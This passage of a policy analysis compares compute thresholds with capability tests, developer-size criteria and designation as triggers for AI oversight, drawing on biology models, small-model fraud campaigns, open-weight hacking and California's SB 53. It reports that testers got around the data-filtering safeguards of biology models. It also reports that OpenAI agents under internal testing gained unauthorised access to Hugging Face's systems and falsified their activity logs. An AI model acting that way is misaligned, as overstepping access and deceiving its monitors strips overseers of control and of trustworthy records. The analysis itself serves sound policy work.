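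ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, designed a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. The company put the largest version's training compute at about 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained on about nine trillion bases, the letters of the genetic code. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and treats each base as a token, so the formula for language models gives 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both models exceed the 10^23 threshold that the 2023 executive order set for biology but are well below 10^25.

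According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), nobody has published a case in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. In the nearest result, researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them proved viable in the laboratory. A later analysis found that the viable designs were close to known sequences.

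Other studies tested the models' safeguards. Evo 2's developers left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model. The fine-tuned version had a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity. ESM3's developers had also removed hazardous material, but testers still got the model to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of their attempts. These tests show that filtering data is a weak safeguard once people can download a model, but they don't show that anyone could turn the output into a weapon.

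Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is an important defence. Wittmann and colleagues, whose work the review describes, found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that existing screening did not reliably detect them. They disclosed the problem privately, and updated screening caught far more of the redesigned proteins. In terms of marginal risk, the tools weakened this defence and the updates restored much of it, though Wittmann and colleagues expect that better design tools will soon require stronger screening.

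Sceptics argue that the real obstacle is laboratory skill, much of which people learn only by practice. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, novices with access to mid-2025 language models were not significantly better than those without at completing laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, although they made slightly more progress on intermediate steps. On computer-based tasks, however, a 2026 study found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

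Both experiments tested chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about design tools. The sceptics' case is strongest for amateurs, because someone who cannot do basic laboratory work will get little from a protein model. It is weaker for trained biologists, organised groups and states, which already have the skills and may gain from better designs. General-purpose models may also reduce the skill required by operating the specialised ones. Chan and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. They consider it an open question whether a freely downloadable model adds anything to what an attacker could get from published sequences and search tools.

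Chan and colleagues favour capability criteria over compute. They group biological AI into tiers by what it could help someone do, how accessible it is and how severe the consequences could be, without considering training compute. They also discuss a proposal to restrict biological datasets according to how useful they would be for misuse.

Accessibility matters because most safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model's parameters. At present, how accessible a tool is bears little relation to how dangerous it is. In a 2025 survey, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and assessed 57 leading ones in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

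### Small language models

Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, tried to measure what a malicious user could do with small language models. Puri defined low-compute models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and calculated from the scores of more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard that the model size needed to reach an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

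The main part of the study estimates the hardware someone would need to repeat four kinds of campaign with small models. Puri based the campaigns on a 2015 email fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti about $46 million, a bot network that posted about 65,000 tweets on the Brexit referendum, the mass production of fake nudes with DeepNude, and telephone fraud with cloned voices. For each campaign, Puri measured the computation needed to generate the text, images or audio on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Puri simulated different model sizes and amounts of content to get a range of requirements, then widened that range tenfold in each direction.

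A large part of every range was within the capacity of a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a high-end desktop chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

Puri's simulation shows that hardware would not stop these campaigns, but it did not test whether the messages would fool anyone. Puri concedes that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size are good enough. The simulation also counts the operations used for inference, while the legal thresholds count training compute.

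The Ubiquiti fraudsters and the Brexit bots didn't use modern language models, so those cases are mainly evidence of the risk that already existed. Small models might make such campaigns cheaper or more convincing, but the simulation doesn't measure this marginal risk.

Laboratory experiments with people provide some of the missing evidence. Puri cites a 2025 study in which language models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In two other experiments, people recognised fake faces or voices from lightweight models only about 60% of the time. Outside the laboratory, the FBI attributed $2.9 billion in losses to business email scams in 2023, but there is little public evidence on how much of that involved small models, or any AI.

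Puri also compared the campaigns with legitimate work, such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems, and found that the legitimate work needed more computation. Hardware limits tight enough to stop the campaigns would therefore disrupt ordinary science and business.

The evidence on hacking has changed more since 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Epoch AI's list of its research, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. The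 result makes the 2024 judgement look out of date, although it came from research and not from a criminal attack.

GLM-5.3 and other leading open-weight models need far more memory than a laptop has, so they are not small in the everyday sense. But as with on-device models, their developers cannot monitor or withdraw private copies. Their safeguards can also be weak. GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

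### From the frontier to a laptop

The risk from downloadable models depends on how quickly they gain the abilities of the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates this delay. Epoch AI has published several estimates, and the investor Tunguz offers a rough one for phones.

| Type of model | Ability compared | Lag | Estimate by |
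|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | General | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Best open-weight models | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Best open-weight models | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Models that run on one gaming graphics card | General | 6–12 months | Epoch AI, August 2025 |
| Models that run on a phone | One coding test | 23 months | Tunguz, 2026 |

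AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks on computer networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and just under seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-protected company. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a closed model four months older.

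In 2025 AISI measured a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI's October figure is for a newer model, GLM-5.3, and uses a different measure, so it is unclear whether the lag is still shrinking.

The figures for consumer hardware are less certain. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the practical lag may be longer than 6 to 12 months. Tunguz's estimate for phones is based on a single programming test.

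Supporters of thresholds expect the largest developers to encounter each hazard first, so they see the lag as warning time. AISI similarly describes it as a period in which defenders can prepare.

But the warning time ends, and no one can recall a model after its release. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI's hacking abilities can no longer be restricted to well-meaning users. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters because of the model's hacking ability, but only by two weeks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Warning time also helps only people who use it. The Firefox attacks worked because fixes reach users some time after they are published.

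How much the lag matters depends on what the leading models could do when it began. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Epoch AI's range for gaming cards applied to those abilities, they would reach home computers by about April 2027, and on Tunguz's figure they would reach phones in 2028. These dates are projections, and AISI cautions that its measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jumps. The lag also limits what we can learn from the safety record so far. If phone models are about two years behind, their record through 2026 is mostly evidence about abilities the leading models had in 2024.

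## What could replace or supplement compute as the trigger for scrutiny?

Governments cannot test every model, so they need a way to choose which to examine. The main alternatives to today's compute thresholds are a lower or adjustable threshold, tests of what a model can do, criteria based on the developer's size, and rules for particular models or types of model. They differ in when they give a regulator an answer, how much they cost, how easily a developer can manipulate them, and which models they misclassify.

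| Trigger | When the answer is known | Cost | How easily gamed | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Before training | Low | Distillation and heavy inference get round it | Misses small specialised models, catches more harmless ones |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | High | Easily, if the developer runs them | Miss abilities the testers fail to draw out |
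| Developer's revenue or spending | Before training | Very low | With difficulty | Misses small firms with strong models |
| Designation by a regulator | Often after release | Moderate | With difficulty | Misses models nobody reports |
| Rules for one type of model or output | Varies | Moderate | Depends on the definition | Miss the same danger from other types |

### A lower threshold for large developers

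Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the proposal, says governments should also be able to block dangerous releases.

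David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November 2026. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he said it was about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. He argued that it would burden small firms and independent developers with costs that the largest companies could easily absorb.

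Sacks's objection fails against Anthropic's proposal as written, because the second condition would exempt the many start-ups that could raise the roughly $7 million in hardware costs needed to reach 10^25. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counts only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as covered. Sacks would have a good case if Congress adopted the 10^25 threshold and dropped the second condition. The comparison with 10^27 is also doubtful, because McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26.

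A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover many of those Claude models, but the DNA model Evo 2, the 8-billion-parameter language model and Stable Diffusion would still fall below it. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a great many harmless models.

The proposal would also cover some small models through a covered developer's risk reports, which are due every six months and would have to discuss all the models it serves to outsiders. SB 53 does not require this. The proposal would still not cover a small model from a company outside the five.

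Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. California's legislators considered a similar power in a version of SB 53 that let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis shows that by September they had removed that power and raised the revenue cutoff from $100 million to $500 million. The state will still review the thresholds every year from 2027, notes the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. It can recommend a new number, but legislators would have to enact it.

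### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger is a rule that applies once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built their voluntary safety frameworks around such triggers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two capability levels, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reached High needed sufficient safeguards before release, and a model that reached Critical needed safeguards during development. In biology, a model reached High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

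Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has comparable "critical capability levels", with early-warning tests meant to show when a model is approaching them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, tied stricter security and stronger protections against misuse to similar capability levels. These documents change often. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its own after the Hugging Face incident.

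These triggers appeal to companies because they require costly safeguards only for models that seem to need them. A dangerous model is covered even if it was trained with little compute, and a large model is exempt if it turns out to be harmless. Companies also have a self-interested reason to like these triggers, because a company that writes its own framework decides what counts as dangerous and as proof.

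This approach still uses compute. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, a measure that adjusts for better algorithms. Even a company with direct access to its models needed a less costly way to decide when to run the expensive tests. Heim and Koessler use a compute threshold for the same purpose, though Anthropic's version moves with each new model.

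The first difficulty is timing. Testers can't test a model until it exists, and by then someone could steal it or it could cause harm during the tests. Testing at intervals during training reduces this problem but costs more.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. They record the best performance the testers achieved, and an attacker with better software or more inference compute may achieve more. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant capability level, though it had not established that it had. Open-weight models are even harder to judge because users can modify them. Researchers restored some of Evo 2's missing abilities by fine-tuning it, so a test of the model as released would have understated what it could be made to do. A useful test of an open-weight model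 has to include the changes that a determined user could make.

Developers also run many of the tests themselves. Anthropic writes in its framework that "self-assessment is not enough" and proposes that a government agency rate outside evaluators, with the best ones assigned at random in high-stakes cases. Outside evaluators currently depend on the companies for access. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that when the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026, they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

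A single, cheap measure of general ability would avoid much of this work. In late November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested one, perplexity, as a yardstick for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is a simple function of the loss L discussed earlier:

perplexity = e^L

Lower perplexity means better prediction. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which improves models in ways that perplexity mostly doesn't measure.

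Kaplan was writing about the most capable models, but his argument applies more strongly to small ones. A small model that is poor at predicting text in general can still become good at finding software flaws through reinforcement learning. Text prediction is not a relevant measure for a protein model or an image generator. Capability triggers therefore need separate tests for each danger, and someone has to design, pay for and update them.

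Lawmakers have mostly not done that work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law because it specifies in detail how federal law would override state law but gives much less detail on the thresholds, the measurement methods and the institutions that would do the assessing.

### The size of the developer

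Revenue and spending are easy to check and known in advance, and a company is unlikely to give up $500 million in sales to avoid publishing a safety framework. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in research spending or AI revenue, and more than 500 staff working on AI. It also includes the familiar compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a separate capability requirement.

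*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, warns against relying on the developer's size, because a rule based only on the company may miss influential models built by small entities. The experts considered compute the most attractive cost-based measure for now, but recommended combining it with other measures.

The legislative findings in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed. The law sets no test for deciding when such models pose that risk.

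A developer's size is a better guide to what it can afford than to what its models can do. A small company may publish a capable protein model, and some products of large companies, such as an autocomplete program, may be harmless. Size is therefore a sensible condition for expensive duties, such as annual audits, but a poor one for cheap duties, such as reporting serious incidents, which a start-up could do without hiring a compliance department. SB 53 partly applies this approach by requiring incident reports from frontier developers of any size.

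### Naming models and types of model

A regulator with the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission has, can correct the mistakes of any general rule. This power works only if officials learn about a dangerous model, and small developers have little reason to tell them. Designation after release also does little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

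President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary American version. Officials designate "covered frontier models" using benchmarks that they may classify, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and the developer then works with the government before release. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail them. However, a developer also cannot easily tell in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders cannot check whether the benchmarks measure anything useful.

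The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the covered models as general-purpose ones that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This definition would cover an efficiently trained frontier model. Because the standard rises with the frontier, it would exclude a model that runs on a phone, even if that model could do everything that had worried officials two years earlier.

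Separate rules for biological or image models, such as the 2023 executive order's biological threshold or the tiers that Chan and colleagues favour, avoid comparing different kinds of model. A rule about output, like the EU's ban on abusive image generators, doesn't require regulators to predict which models will be dangerous, but it covers only the harm its drafters had in mind.

Some measures need no trigger. The second half of Anthropic's framework recommends defences that would work "wherever the capability originates", including screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early, and replacing outdated software in critical infrastructure. These are the only proposals here that would help against a model nobody knew was dangerous. However, these defences take years to build, and Anthropic says that comparable defences against loss of control are less developed.

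### California after the Hugging Face incident

Accounts differ on why SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 incident, in which models being tested internally gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. McCandlish blames the compute threshold, state officials cite the kinds of incident the law covers, and OpenAI's proposed amendment suggests the problem was that the models had not been released.

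The compute explanation is possible but unproven, because the amount of compute used to train the models involved is not public. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts already put some of OpenAI's models above 10^26 operations, the same number SB 1047 used. If compute was the deciding factor, it is hard to defend Senator Wiener's statement to Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the incident.

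The state's explanation is stronger. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. That could refer to compute or to severity, but a spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The law's list of critical safety incidents is short. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the damage is far greater.

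One item on the list might have applied, because it covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. But the item only counts deception that occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. State officials evidently did not think the incident qualified.

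The models' unreleased status is the weakest explanation on its own, because SB 53 already covers some risks from unreleased models. It requires large developers to send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. OpenAI's amendment would still close much of the gap. According to Constantin, it would make developers monitor frontier models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would change both the definition of an incident and the stage at which the law applies.

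SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is therefore the best-supported reason, since it would probably have excluded the incident regardless of how much compute was used to train the models. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have been enough. Anthropic's framework defines these incidents in similar terms, so a break-in that injured nobody might have gone unreported under it too.

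Laws that don't depend on compute can reach the developer of a model of any size, but only after something has gone wrong. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance law, seeking to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory faces. Such lawsuits are little threat to someone who has published a model anonymously.

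Two days after the lawsuit, Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations drawn up with a panel of four experts. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. Independent testing would cover training and development as well as release. Lost Coast Outpost adds that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days, and that the state would license auditors and might assign them to companies.

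This is a large change in scope from SB 53. The governor's summary gives no compute or revenue limit for the baseline standards, so read literally, they would apply to a start-up with a model that runs on a laptop. Only developers of large systems would have to demonstrate an emergency shutdown. That limit is practical as well as political, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's laptop.

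Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They support letting companies design their own safety practices while the state checks the results, and they list which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the law for years. They also want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

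Incident reporting is the easiest of these duties to extend to small models, because it requires little work from developers until something goes wrong. It works less well for open-weight models, whose developers may never learn what users have done with them. California's legislators can introduce bills based on the recommendations when they return on 7 December 2026, and they will have to decide whether "all AI companies" includes developers whose models SB 53 doesn't cover.
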